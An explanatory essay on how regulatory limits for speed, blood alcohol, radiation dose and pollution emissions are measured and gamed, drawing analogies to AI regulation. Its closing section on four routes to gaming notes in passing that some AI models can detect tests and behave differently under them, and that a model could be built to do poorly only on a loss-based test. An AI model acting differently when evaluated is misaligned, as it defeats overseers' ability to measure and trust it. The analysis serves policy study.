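Alcohol slows a driver's reactions and weakens their judgement, and the risk of a crash rises more and more steeply as blood alcohol concentration increases. Under older laws, prosecutors had to prove that alcohol had impaired the driver, often from a police officer's account of how the person walked, spoke or steered. Such evidence was easy to dispute, and a habitual drinker might seem sober while driving badly. Once breath and blood tests became practical, legislatures could make it an offence to drive above a set concentration,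 which lawyers call a "per se" limit. Prosecutors could then rely on a valid reading over the limit, without having to prove that the driver was impaired.

Many American states first set this limit at 0.10 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood and later lowered it to 0.08. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, helped make the case to other states with its studies of California and Illinois. Utah was the first state to adopt a limit of 0.05, which took effect at the end of 2018. Opponents predicted more arrests and no gain in safety, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Alcohol Out of the Driver’s Seat* (2022).

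NHTSA's *Evaluation of Utah’s .05 BAC Per Se Law* (2022) found that fatal crashes per mile driven were 19.8% lower in 2019 than in 2016, before the legislature passed the law, while they fell 5.6% in the rest of the country. The opponents were right about drunk-driving arrests, which rose modestly from 76 to 84 per 100,000 residents between the last quarter of 2018 and the last quarter of 2019, as Insurance Journal's *Fewer Crashes After Utah Sets Nation’s Strictest DUI Law, Study Shows* (2022) reported.

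The new limit probably did not cause the whole improvement. Alcohol-related deaths made up only 16% of Utah's road deaths from 2018 to 2022, according to the Utah Highway Safety Office's *Report on Utah's 0.05 BAC Law* (2024), so fewer drunk drivers can hardly account for a fall of nearly a fifth in all fatal crashes. Alcohol-related deaths also rose in 2020, 2021 and 2022 before falling in 2023. The evidence for Utah's 0.05 limit is encouraging but much weaker than the evidence that slower traffic saves lives.

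### Why these numbers hold up

Speed does well on all three tests for a regulatory number. A police officer can measure it instantly with a radar gun, whereas proposed "speed limits" on AI research have no equivalent tool. The driver can read it on the dashboard and easily change it. It is also hard to game, because slowing down to obey the law reduces both the energy of a crash and the distance needed to stop.

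Drivers can still brake for a speed camera and speed up afterwards. Some police forces therefore time cars between two distant points and calculate their average speed. On 37 km of Norwegian road with this system, mean speed fell from 82 to 76 km/h and injury crashes fell by 21%, according to Elvik and colleagues.

Speed is still linked to harm even though cars have improved. Elvik and colleagues suggest that the link may even have become stronger, because a car with emergency braking might avoid a collision at 50 km/h but not at 55, while an older car would have crashed at both speeds.

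Blood alcohol works a little less well than speed. Police can measure it easily, and a driver cannot easily fake a low reading, but few drivers carry a meter, so most have to estimate their level from what they have drunk, their weight and how much they have eaten. The American Beverage Institute, a restaurant group, warned that a 120-pound woman could exceed Utah's limit after a single drink. The same concentration also impairs some drivers more than others, so its link to risk varies.

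### The offences behind the number

Both limits punish some people who would have got home safely. A skilled driver may break the speed limit on an empty motorway without putting anyone in much danger, while a driver who obeys it may be dangerous because they are looking at a phone in fog. A radar gun cannot detect most causes of crashes other than speed. Van den Berghe and colleagues cite estimates that speeding directly causes only about 10 to 15% of crashes and 30% of fatal ones, even when it includes driving too fast for the conditions while under the limit.

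Letting drivers choose their own speeds would avoid restricting careful ones, but Elvik concluded in 2009 that free choice was unlikely to produce the best result for society. Setting a higher limit on motorways than on winding country roads catches fewer safe drivers than a single limit for all roads.

The law relies on standards to cover dangerous driving below the limit. The judges who freed Stanko stressed that Montana could still prosecute people for reckless or careless driving. The Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* now sets a daytime limit of 70 mph on ordinary highways, but also requires drivers to go no faster than is "reasonable and prudent" in the conditions. Drivers therefore know one speed that is always too fast, and a court has to judge what was reasonable only when someone below that speed seems to have driven badly.

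Negligence law can also hold drivers liable for crashes below the speed limit. A driver who hits a child at 28 mph in a 30 mph zone may have to pay damages if a careful person would have slowed down on seeing children playing by the road.

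## How do radiation dose limits govern a harm that cannot be seen?

The main harm from a low dose of radiation is cancer, which appears late and is hard to trace to a cause, partly because about 20% of Americans die of cancer in any case. Unlike after a car crash, a court usually cannot work out who caused the harm, and victims may never sue, as Shavell pointed out.

If a nuclear plant exposed 100,000 neighbours to the legal maximum radiation dose for their whole lives, official estimates imply that about 350 of them would die of cancer as a result, in addition to the 20,000 who would have died of it anyway. The chance that the plant caused any one of these 20,350 deaths would be 1.7%. Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so every family could lose its case even though the plant had killed 350 people. Regulators therefore limit the dose instead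 of waiting for the harm.

### How the sievert is built

The absorbed dose is the energy that radiation deposits in body tissue, divided by the mass of that tissue. One gray (Gy) is one joule per kilogram.

The same absorbed dose can do very different amounts of damage. Alpha particles, which plutonium emits, release their energy in short, dense tracks that cells find hard to repair. Experts therefore multiply the absorbed dose by a factor for the type of radiation, which is 1 for X-rays and gamma rays and 20 for alpha particles. Organs also differ in how readily they develop cancer, so a second factor represents each organ's share of the total risk. These shares add up to 1 for the whole body. The result is the effective dose, in sieverts (Sv):

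effective dose = sum over all organs of (absorbed dose × radiation factor × tissue factor)

The lungs have a tissue factor of 0.12, and alpha radiation has a radiation weighting factor of 20. If the lungs absorb 1 milligray (mGy) of alpha radiation and the rest of the body absorbs none, the effective dose is 1 × 20 × 0.12, or 2.4 millisieverts (mSv). The same absorbed dose of gamma rays, which have a weighting factor of 1, would give 0.12 mSv.

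No instrument can measure effective dose directly. A worker's badge records radiation at one point on the body, and the effective dose is then calculated using factors chosen by a committee of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body. Effective dose resembles the capability indexes proposed for AI in this respect. The ICRP has changed the factors as evidence accumulated. The table shows the effective dose from 10 mGy of X-rays to a single organ under its last three sets of recommendations.

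| Organ receiving 10 mGy | 1977 factors | 1990 factors | 2007 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 1.5 mSv | 0.5 mSv | 1.2 mSv |
| Ovaries or testes | 2.5 mSv | 2.0 mSv | 0.8 mSv |
| Lungs | 1.2 mSv | 1.2 mSv | 1.2 mSv |

The factors are also averaged over both sexes and all ages, although the same exposure is more dangerous to a child than to an elderly person.

American rules still rely mostly on the 1977 method. A rule that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in July 2026 would let operators choose from a list of newer methods. An operator could in principle pick whichever method gave the lowest dose, although it would have to document its choice for inspectors. The ICRP advises adding old doses to new ones without correcting for the change of factors, so a worker's career total may combine sieverts calculated in slightly different ways.

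Even the public's exposure is usually an estimate. Nuclear plant operators calculate the dose to a hypothetical neighbour who eats the most local food and spends the most time near the site, so real neighbours should receive less than the official figure.

### The limits and the risk they allow

The ICRP recommends a limit of 1 mSv a year for members of the public, on top of natural background radiation and medical treatment. For workers it recommends an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year. The United States uses the same public limit but allows workers 50 mSv every year.

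The ICRP puts the risk of cancer at about 5.5% per sievert, which gives some weight to nonfatal cancers. A person who receives 1 mSv a year for 70 years accumulates 0.07 Sv, which implies an added risk of 0.07 × 5.5%, or roughly 0.4%. The NRC uses 5% per sievert for fatal cancer alone and arrives at 0.35%, which would raise the average American's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%.

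The limit for workers permits far more. Someone who received 50 mSv a year for 40 years would accumulate 2 Sv, which at 5% per sievert adds 10% to their risk of dying of cancer. David Richardson, an epidemiologist at the University of California, Irvine, puts the added lifetime risk of cancer at 20% (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). The higher figure presumably includes cancers that patients survive. The US workplace safety agency treats one extra death per 1,000 workers as a significant risk. At the same rate of 5% per sievert, a worker reaches that level after 20 mSv, less than half of what the limit allows in a single year. Few workers receive close to the maximum year after year, but the limit alone would not prevent it.

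When the NRC adopted its current limits in 1991, it wanted radiation workers to face about the same risk of death as people in other industries. That comparison depends on the estimated risk per sievert, which has risen. The ICRP's 1977 estimate was 1.25%, according to comments in the NRC's files on an earlier revision of its rules. The NRC now uses a figure four times as high. The ICRP responded to newer evidence by cutting its recommended limit for workers from 50 to 20 mSv. The NRC declined to make the same cut in 1991, citing its regulatory experience, and in 2012 its commissioners rejected a staff proposal to prepare for a lower limit.

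### Is there a safe dose?

Some radiation injuries, such as skin burns, occur only above a threshold dose, so regulators can set a limit well below it and be confident of preventing them. Cancer is harder to deal with because a larger dose makes it more likely but not more severe, and nobody has found a dose below which the added risk is zero.

Regulators therefore use the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that the added risk of cancer is proportional to dose even at the lowest doses, so a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the added risk. Some versions use a shallower slope at low doses. The main evidence for the model comes from survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, among whom deaths from solid cancers (those other than blood cancers) rise in proportion to dose down to about 100 mGy. Below that, random variation and small biases in the data increasingly hide any effect.

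The cancer deaths caused by low doses of radiation are hard to detect because so many people die of cancer anyway. If researchers compared 50,000 people who each received 100 mSv with 50,000 who received none, about 10,000 in each group would die of cancer regardless of the radiation. At a risk of 5% per sievert, the radiation would kill another 250 people in the exposed group. Chance alone would typically make the two totals differ by about 126, so the effect would be barely detectable. At 10 mSv there would be only 25 extra deaths, and researchers would need five million people in each group to detect the effect as clearly. With groups that large, a slight difference in smoking habits could change the death totals more than the radiation would.

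Nuclear workers provide further evidence, because their employers recorded their doses for decades. INWORKS, a study led by Richardson, pooled the records of 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States and followed them for about 35 years on average. By the time of its 2023 results, 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers. The researchers compared death rates among workers with different cumulative doses, allowing ten years for a cancer to develop. The death rate from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray (90% confidence interval 27% to 77%). A worker with a total dose of 20 mGy would thus have a death rate from solid cancers about 1% higher than an unexposed colleague's.

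Among workers with less than 100 mGy, the slope was steeper, at 112% per gray, though with a wide interval of 45% to 180%. This counts against the view that low doses are harmless and suggests that the linear model might understate the risk. Below about 20 mGy, however, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

Critics of INWORKS point out that it had no individual smoking records, that early badges measured some kinds of radiation poorly, and that the doses left out medical scans. Smoking is the most obvious worry, since heavier smoking among the more exposed workers could produce an effect this small. But the result changed only modestly when the researchers excluded lung cancer, where smoking would distort the result most. Badge errors are harder to dismiss, and they make the exact slope less certain than the confidence interval suggests.

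Critics also object to a straight line on biological grounds. Cells repair damaged DNA, and some evidence suggests that a small dose stimulates their defences. Advocates of "hormesis" claim that low doses are good for people. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon LNT, partly on these grounds. The agency rejected them in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for hormesis and no authoritative scientific body that supported using it to set rules.

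The NRC's 2026 proposal also cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold for cancer would probably be no higher than 10 mSv, well below the annual limit for workers. There is good evidence that a dose of 100 mSv causes some cancers, but little basis for saying what 1 mSv does. LNT is a defensible way to estimate the risk at low doses, but the 350 deaths among the plant's neighbours are calculated from the model, and no researcher could confirm them by counting.

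### Keeping doses below the limit

If every dose carries some risk, a worker who receives 49 mSv is hardly safer than one who receives 51. American rules have therefore long required operators to keep doses not only below the limit but also "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Montana's current traffic law likewise combines a numerical limit with a standard.

Whether a dose reduction is reasonable depends on its cost. NRC guidance values cutting the total dose to everyone exposed by one sievert at $520,000 in 2014 dollars. Economists calculate a figure like this by multiplying the value of preventing one death by the risk of death per sievert. If that risk is 5%, $520,000 per sievert implies a value of about $10 million per death prevented.

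Suppose a $30,000 shield would spare each of ten workers 1 mSv a year for five years. Avoiding that total dose of 0.05 Sv is worth $26,000, so the operator could reasonably do without the shield. If it would spare each worker 2 mSv a year, the benefit would be $52,000 and the operator should buy it.

The NRC found that operators differ widely in what they spend to avoid a given dose, and that most spend well above the official figure. The agency blames the vagueness of the word "reasonable" and the fear of penalties. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Pappas that people "just drove doses as low as possible". Montana's judges similarly complained that the state's old speed law was vague.

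### The American reform of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA as part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order said that they lacked a sound scientific basis and forced plants to protect people from radiation "below naturally occurring levels". The public limit is small compared with the 6.2 mSv or so that the average American receives each year from natural and human-made sources, but this does not show that the limit is irrational. Under LNT, natural radiation causes cancers too, and whether a plant should prevent an extra dose depends on what prevention costs, not on how much radiation people already receive.

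The order also told the NRC to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses below which operators need not take further precautions. Anonymous sources in E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026) said an early draft would have dropped both LNT and ALARA. ANS's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reported that Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, had urged the agency to end ALARA and raise the dose limits.

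The NRC's July 2026 proposal was more cautious. The agency kept the linear model because it found no accepted replacement, and it concluded that the evidence did not support a simple pass-or-fail limit for cancer. It proposed to replace ALARA with a series of triggers below the existing caps. Employers would have to train workers expected to receive 1 mSv a year and monitor the doses of those expected to receive 5 mSv. Both duties already exist. For doses to the public, the agency's guidance would let operators ignore those below 0.25 mSv a year and weigh costs against benefits for those between 0.25 and 1 mSv.

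The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" and that the standards for exposure were not changing, as McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. However, the proposal would let workers exceed the annual limit if their doses stayed within a multi-year limit, and let operators apply for higher public limits in particular cases. It would also raise the level at which a plant must act on its radioactive emissions from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year.

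Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer at Kansas State University, told Pappas that public doses were now well below 0.25 mSv but might not stay there without pressure from regulators. By the NRC's figures, 70 years at the new level would add about 0.09% to a person's risk of fatal cancer, compared with 0.04% at the old level. The expected benefit is also small. The agency estimates that the industry would save $9.5 million a year, while a single large plant can cost more than $30 billion. If that estimate is right, ALARA did not make American reactors expensive, although clearer rules may help developers of small reactors.

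The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors and laboratories, had dropped ALARA before the NRC made its proposal. The NRC took comments until 31 August, according to ANS's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. AIP reported that the NRC had told a public meeting earlier in the year that its final rules would come in November. The first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations under the order became final in October, but it concerned the test data that companies may use in licence applications, as gHale (2026) explained in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*.

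### Limits on the chance of a meltdown

Dose limits mainly govern radiation from a plant's normal operation. For accidents, the NRC also has goals stated as probabilities. Under a 1986 policy, reactor accidents should raise nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident of any kind, and their risk of dying of cancer, by no more than 0.1% each. Roughly two in 1,000 Americans die of cancer each year, so the cancer goal allows about two extra cancer deaths a year per million nearby residents.

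The public dose limit of 1 mSv carries a risk of about 50 in a million, 25 times the NRC's goal for accidents. The limit protects the most exposed person while the goal concerns the average neighbour, but the gap shows how much more strictly the NRC treats accidents.

Nobody can measure a risk of two in a million at a particular plant, so engineers use a more convenient target, no more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of severe damage to the reactor core. They still have to calculate that chance, as aircraft makers do with their one-in-a-billion failures. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each safety system would fail, and multiply the probabilities.

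Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside power once in 20 years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails 3% of the time, and if both fail, there is a 20% chance that staff cannot restore power before the core overheats. If the generators fail independently, the chance of core damage is 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.2, or about one in 110,000 per year. But if one in ten generator failures has a cause that disables both, the chance rises to about one in 27,000. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

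Experience provides only a rough check on such calculations. If each of the roughly 95 American reactors had a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, about one core would be damaged per century. Worldwide, commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had at least five core meltdowns, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, although this rate mixes old designs with new ones and three of the five meltdowns had the same cause. An inspector can check a worker's recorded dose by testing the badge, but challenging a plant's core-damage figure means arguing with its engineers about estimates such as how often two generators fail together.

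## How do emission limits work, and how have firms defeated the measurement?

People harmed by air pollution, like people harmed by radiation, usually cannot trace their illness to its source, so governments limit what comes out of chimneys and exhaust pipes. Some limits cover a total, such as the sulphur dioxide a country's power stations emit in a year, and others cover a rate, such as the nitrogen oxides a car emits per kilometre.

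A rate limit controls how dirty an activity is but not how much of it people do. If cars may emit 0.05 grams of a pollutant per kilometre and a country's drivers cover 400 billion kilometres a year, their cars may emit 20,000 tonnes. If they drive a quarter further, the total can rise to 25,000 tonnes without any car breaking the limit. A cap on the total would prevent that rise, but officials would have to measure every source all year and divide the permitted tonnage among the polluters, which is feasible for a few thousand chimneys but hardly for millions of cars.

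### The sulphur dioxide cap

In the 1980s, Americans grew worried that sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations was causing acid rain that damaged lakes and forests. Congress passed a law in 1990 to cut annual emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. According to *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012), the law covered the 263 most polluting generating units from 1995, and from 2000 it capped the total emissions of about 3,200 units at 8.95 million tons a year, half the power industry's 1980 total.

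The government divided the cap into allowances of one ton each and gave them to power stations for free. A company could sell the allowances it didn't need or save them for later years. If it emitted more than its allowances permitted, it had to buy more allowances or pay a fine of $2,000 per excess ton.

Suppose two power stations each emit 10,000 tons and receive 5,000 allowances. The first can cut emissions for $100 a ton by buying cleaner coal, while the second would need equipment that costs $500 a ton. If each cuts 5,000 tons, together they spend $3 million. If the first cuts all 10,000 tons and sells its allowances to the second, total emissions still halve, but the cuts cost only $1 million.

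Trading of this kind requires a reliable measurement from every chimney. Officials had previously estimated emissions from coal samples and engineering formulas. The new programme required monitors that sample the chimney gas continuously. In 1995 their readings were 7% higher on average than the old method's estimates, according to *Cost Savings, Market Performance, and Economic Benefits* (Burtraw, 1998).

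The power stations install and maintain their own monitors, so a plant might be tempted to let one fail on a dirty day. A US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule for missing data removes that temptation (EPA, 2021). After a short gap, the plant fills in the average of the readings before and after. As gaps become longer or more frequent, the plant must report higher figures, up to the most it could emit. Monitors supplied 99.4% of the data from 2015 to 2019.

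The rule can harm a plant whose monitor really does break. A Texas power station reported almost four times as much sulphur dioxide in 2025 as in 2024, and its owner blamed the increase on a broken monitor and the EPA's rule (Reilly, 2026, *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*).

Power stations emitted 15.9 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1990 and 10.2 million in 2004, although they generated 25% more electricity from coal. Emissions per unit of electricity fell by roughly half. The industry met the final cap in 2007, and by 2010 it emitted 5.1 million tons. Almost every company complied. The EPA's *Acid Rain Program Results* reports that the amount of sulphate that fell in rain dropped by more than 70% between 1989–1991 and 2020–2022, and attributes this to the program, later regulations and changes in the energy industry.

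Schmalensee and Stavins cite estimates that the programme brought benefits worth $59 billion to $116 billion a year, at an annual cost of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95% of the benefit came from people breathing in fewer fine sulphate particles, an effect Congress had not been aiming for. Lakes and forests recovered more slowly than scientists had expected. Sulphur dioxide was a better proxy for harm than anyone knew when Congress chose the cap.

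### What made the cuts cheap

In 1990 a study for the EPA predicted that the programme would eventually cost between $1.9 billion and $5.5 billion a year. By 1998 the best estimates were around $1 billion. Burtraw concluded that costs would be almost half of what legislators had been led to expect. He showed that the fifteenfold fall claimed by some politicians and commentators came from comparing the then-current price of an allowance with a cost that companies would not face until about 2010.

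Critics also doubt that trading deserves most of the credit. The government had freed railways to set their own prices, and the cost of carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early cuts in emissions to this change.

In *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017) modelled how 761 generating units would have responded to a uniform rate limit that produced the same total emissions as trading did. They found that trading saved about $200 million in 2002, whereas earlier studies had predicted savings of between $784 million and $1.92 billion a year. They consider their estimate a lower bound, partly because it excludes the value of saving allowances for later.

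Some alternatives that Congress considered in the 1980s would have forced the dirtiest plants to install scrubbers, which wash sulphur out of the smoke, rather than letting them switch to cheap low-sulphur coal. Much of the saving therefore came from letting companies choose their own methods, which a simple rate limit also allows.

The cap eventually stopped limiting emissions. The law did not let the EPA lower it as evidence of harm to health accumulated, and in 2008 a court struck down the agency's attempt to tighten it by another route. Stricter limits on individual states then made the national allowances almost worthless. Their price had passed $1,200 in 2005 but was 56 cents at the EPA's 2012 auction. Reilly reported that coal plants generated more electricity in 2025 and their sulphur dioxide emissions rose by 18%, to 705,000 tons. The old cap could not prevent the rise, because the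 plants were still emitting less than a tenth of what it allowed.

### How Volkswagen passed the test

A chimney monitor runs all year, but regulators traditionally tested cars for a few minutes in a laboratory before the manufacturer could sell them. The car's driving wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds, so the manufacturer knows in advance exactly what the car will have to do.

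In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, decided to test diesel cars on the road in the United States. It hoped to show European legislators that diesels could have low nitrogen oxide emissions, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University centre that did the work. The engineers put a portable gas analyser in each of three cars and drove them through cities in California, along highways and up and down a mountain. Two of the cars were also given the standard test on rollers at the state's laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) published the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*.

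| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Under 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | No result | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain route |

The engineers had looked for faults in the cars and found none. A cold start could not explain the results either. Diesel cars usually emit more nitrogen oxides before they warm up, but only the laboratory test included a cold start, so the road readings should have been lower.

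Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers and warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later made clear that Cars A and B were Volkswagens. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. On 3 September 2015 its engineers admitted to California's regulators that they had used a "defeat device".

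The device was software that detected emissions tests from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. A car tested on rollers can run for miles without anyone steering. The software ran the exhaust-cleaning system properly when it detected a test and let emissions rise at other times. Volkswagen had installed it in about 11 million cars worldwide.

Testing more cars in the laboratory would not have exposed the device, because every car would have passed. Road tests later found high emissions from other makes too. In *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, Besch, Chalagalla and Carder reported that 2015 Jeeps emitted 4 to 8 times the limit on urban and rural roads, and Ram 1500 pickup trucks emitted up to about 25 times the limit on highways.

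### Europe's gap between official and real fuel use

European carmakers also obtained flattering test results without secret software. The European Union (EU) limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. An engine's carbon dioxide emissions are proportional to the fuel it burns, so researchers can compare the official figures with drivers' fuel records. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that real emissions exceeded official ones by 4% for cars registered in 2001 and by about 37% for those registered in 2016. The old laboratory test was undemanding and let carmakers choose favourable conditions, such as a fully charged battery.

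In 2017 the EU began to replace this test with one that better resembles ordinary driving. German drivers' records suggest that the new test greatly narrowed the gap. For cars registered in 2018, the gap was 30% under the old test but only about 8% under the new one. Under the new test, it then rose to about 12% for cars registered in 2023.

Since 2021, the EU has also required new cars to carry a meter that records fuel use and distance. Díaz and colleagues analysed readings from about 8 million cars and found a larger gap, 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. The German drivers who volunteer their fuel records mostly own their cars, while the meters also cover company cars, which have tended to show larger gaps.

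The EU added a road test for nitrogen oxides, with portable analysers like those used in California. Officials had started work on it before the Volkswagen scandal. ICCT (2014) collected data from 97 road trips by 15 diesel cars, and most of the European data came from members of the working group that was preparing the new test. When the road test took effect in 2017, it still allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

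These repairs did not fix the figures for plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery for a certain distance and then on petrol or diesel. Officials have to guess how much of their driving is electric. They call this share the utility factor:

official emissions = utility factor × emissions on battery + (1 − utility factor) × emissions on fuel

Suppose a car emits no carbon dioxide when it runs on its battery and 160 grams per kilometre when it runs on petrol. If officials assume that 85% of its driving is electric, its rating is 24 grams per kilometre. If the owner rarely plugs it in and only 25% of its driving is electric, it emits an average of 120 grams per kilometre.

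Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted five times their official figure. The campaign group Transport and Environment found that those registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams per kilometre, against an official 24 (reported in The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*). Real emissions had risen about 5% in a year, while official emissions had fallen about 15%.

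The low ratings can save manufacturers money. If a manufacturer's average exceeds its target, the EU charges it €95 per excess gram for each new car it registered that year (LeRaffl, 2026, *Good on Paper*). Rating one hybrid at 24 grams instead of 145 therefore saves a manufacturer already over its target about €11,500.

The EU had planned to make the utility factor more realistic for newly approved models from 29 November 2026, but the European carmakers' association wanted the change cancelled. The day before it was due, the European Commission proposed delaying it until 2030 (Potter, *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*). LeRaffl reports that the delay would apply to hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km and that a committee will vote on it on 8 December.

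Official figures that understate emissions have hidden how little Europe's new cars have improved, apart from zero-emission models. From 2018 to 2023, official average emissions from new cars fell by 28%, while real emissions fell by an estimated 15%. Excluding zero-emission cars, real emissions fell by only 1%.

### Heavier cars and diluted smoke

Japan's fuel-economy rules let heavier cars use more fuel, with targets that eased in steps as weight increased. Under the targets for 2010, a petrol car weighing 1,265 kg had to travel 16 km per litre, while one a kilogram heavier had to travel only 13 km. A manufacturer struggling to meet the first target could add a little weight to qualify for the easier one.

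In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018), the economists Koichiro Ito and James Sallee looked for signs of this and found cars bunched just above the steps. If manufacturers had ignored the steps, the number of models should have varied smoothly with weight. When the government moved the steps, the bunches moved too, which is hard to explain by customers' tastes. They estimated that the rules had made about 10% of Japanese cars heavier, by 110 kg on average. This was legal, but extra weight increases fuel use and makes a car more dangerous to anyone it hits.

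Cigarette makers found a legal way to lower their official tar figures. From 1967 the US government's standard smoking machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute and collected the tar. Cigarette makers put tiny holes in their filters, which let in air and diluted the smoke. The machine then recorded less tar, and the companies sold the cigarettes as "light".

Smokers want a certain amount of nicotine, so when the smoke is weak they take bigger and more frequent puffs than the machine does, and many cover the holes with their lips or fingers. Health Canada later introduced a more intense test, in which the machine takes a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds, or 110 millilitres a minute instead of 35. The test also blocks all the holes, so no air comes in to dilute the smoke.

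In 2001 a review by the US National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that decades of changes in cigarette design had reduced the disease caused by smoking. The low readings may have done harm, since some smokers switched to light cigarettes instead of quitting. The US Federal Trade Commission withdrew its support for the original test in 2008.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control. For example, central banks had noticed that the money supply moved with other parts of the economy, but the relationship became unreliable once they tried to use it to guide policy. People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply as "a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure."

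In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen, only one of which requires anyone to exploit the measure.

In the "regressional" variant, choosing the best scores also selects for lucky errors. If half the variation in cars' emission readings is measurement error, cars that test 20% below average actually emit only about 10% less than average. Repeating the test reduces this problem.

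The "extremal" variant arises when people push a measure beyond the range in which it was informative. Among cigarettes with ordinary filters, a lower tar reading might be a fair sign of less tar inhaled, but that relationship may not hold for a cigarette with so many holes that the machine draws in mostly air.

The "causal" variant occurs when a measure correlates with a goal but does not cause it. For example, if expensive cars have cleaner exhausts because they contain newer equipment, a rule that raises car prices will not make exhausts cleaner.

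In the "adversarial" variant, which is the closest to gaming in regulation, someone with different aims exploits the measure, as Volkswagen did. Unlike random error, a firm's reward for gaming a rule grows as the rule becomes more expensive to obey.

### Four routes and their safeguards

The cases above involve four routes by which a number can improve without a matching fall in harm. Each calls for a different safeguard.

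| Route | Example | Safeguard | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behave differently under test | Volkswagen's software | Unannounced tests in normal use, or permanent meters | Products that can still detect the test, and tampering with meters |
| Design to the instrument | Holes in cigarette filters | Tests that resemble real use, with corrections from real-world data | Differences between users, and slow or blocked corrections |
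| Bunch at the line | Heavier cars in Japan | Smooth slopes instead of steps, or a charge for every unit | A slope that still rewards extra weight |
| Shift the harm | Tall chimneys | Measurements of other places and other kinds of harm | Harms that nobody has thought to measure |

A product can behave differently under test only if it can detect the test, as some AI models can. Road tests are harder for a car to detect, and a permanent meter leaves no separate test to detect, but regulators then have to protect the meter. European carmakers have little to gain from a false meter reading, because their targets depend on official laboratory values. That would change if the EU used the meters to set ratings or adjust targets. The EU would then need independent checks of the meters and something like the EPA's rule for missing chimney data.

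Designing a product to suit the test is harder to stop because the product may behave the same during the test and afterwards. A cigarette, for example, has the same ventilation holes in the testing machine as in a smoker's mouth. An AI developer facing a limit on pretraining loss could build a model that predicts the test text poorly but performs well at other tasks. A more realistic test helps, as Europe's did, but manufacturers can study that one too. Regulators therefore need to keep comparing test results with results in real use and correct the difference promptly. The example of plug-in hybrids shows that having the data is not enough if the correction is repeatedly delayed.

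Bunching comes from the shape of the rule, so better instruments do nothing about it. Japan could have replaced its stepped targets with a smooth slope, which would have removed the large reward for adding the last kilogram needed to reach the next step. But manufacturers would still have had some reason to add weight, because heavier cars would still have faced easier targets. Giving every car the same target would remove that reason but make large cars much harder to sell. The sulphur dioxide market handled the problem well. Each extra ton used up an allowance that the company could have sold, so the company had a reason to keep cutting a plant's emissions, whatever their level. Under a fixed limit, a manufacturer has no such reason to make a car cleaner once it complies.

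Acid rain was partly the result of electricity companies moving their pollution elsewhere. In the 1970s the government limited the concentration of sulphur dioxide in local air, and the companies responded by building more than 400 tall chimneys, many over 500 feet high. Instruments correctly measured an improvement in the air near the plants, but the gas travelled tens or hundreds of miles and came down as acidic rain, snow or particles.

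The national cap counted every ton wherever it landed, so tall chimneys no longer helped firms comply. But it also treated all tons as equal, although a ton does more damage upwind of a city than in a thinly populated area. Chan and colleagues found that trading moved emissions from the sparsely populated West towards the Midwest and East. In 2002 this caused $2.1 billion more damage to health than if each plant had kept to its own allowances, including those it had saved. That was only 1.8% of the total damage from the plants' emissions, and they warn against comparing it with their $200 million estimate of savings, which covers fewer plants. A market could reduce the problem by requiring more allowances for a ton emitted near more people.

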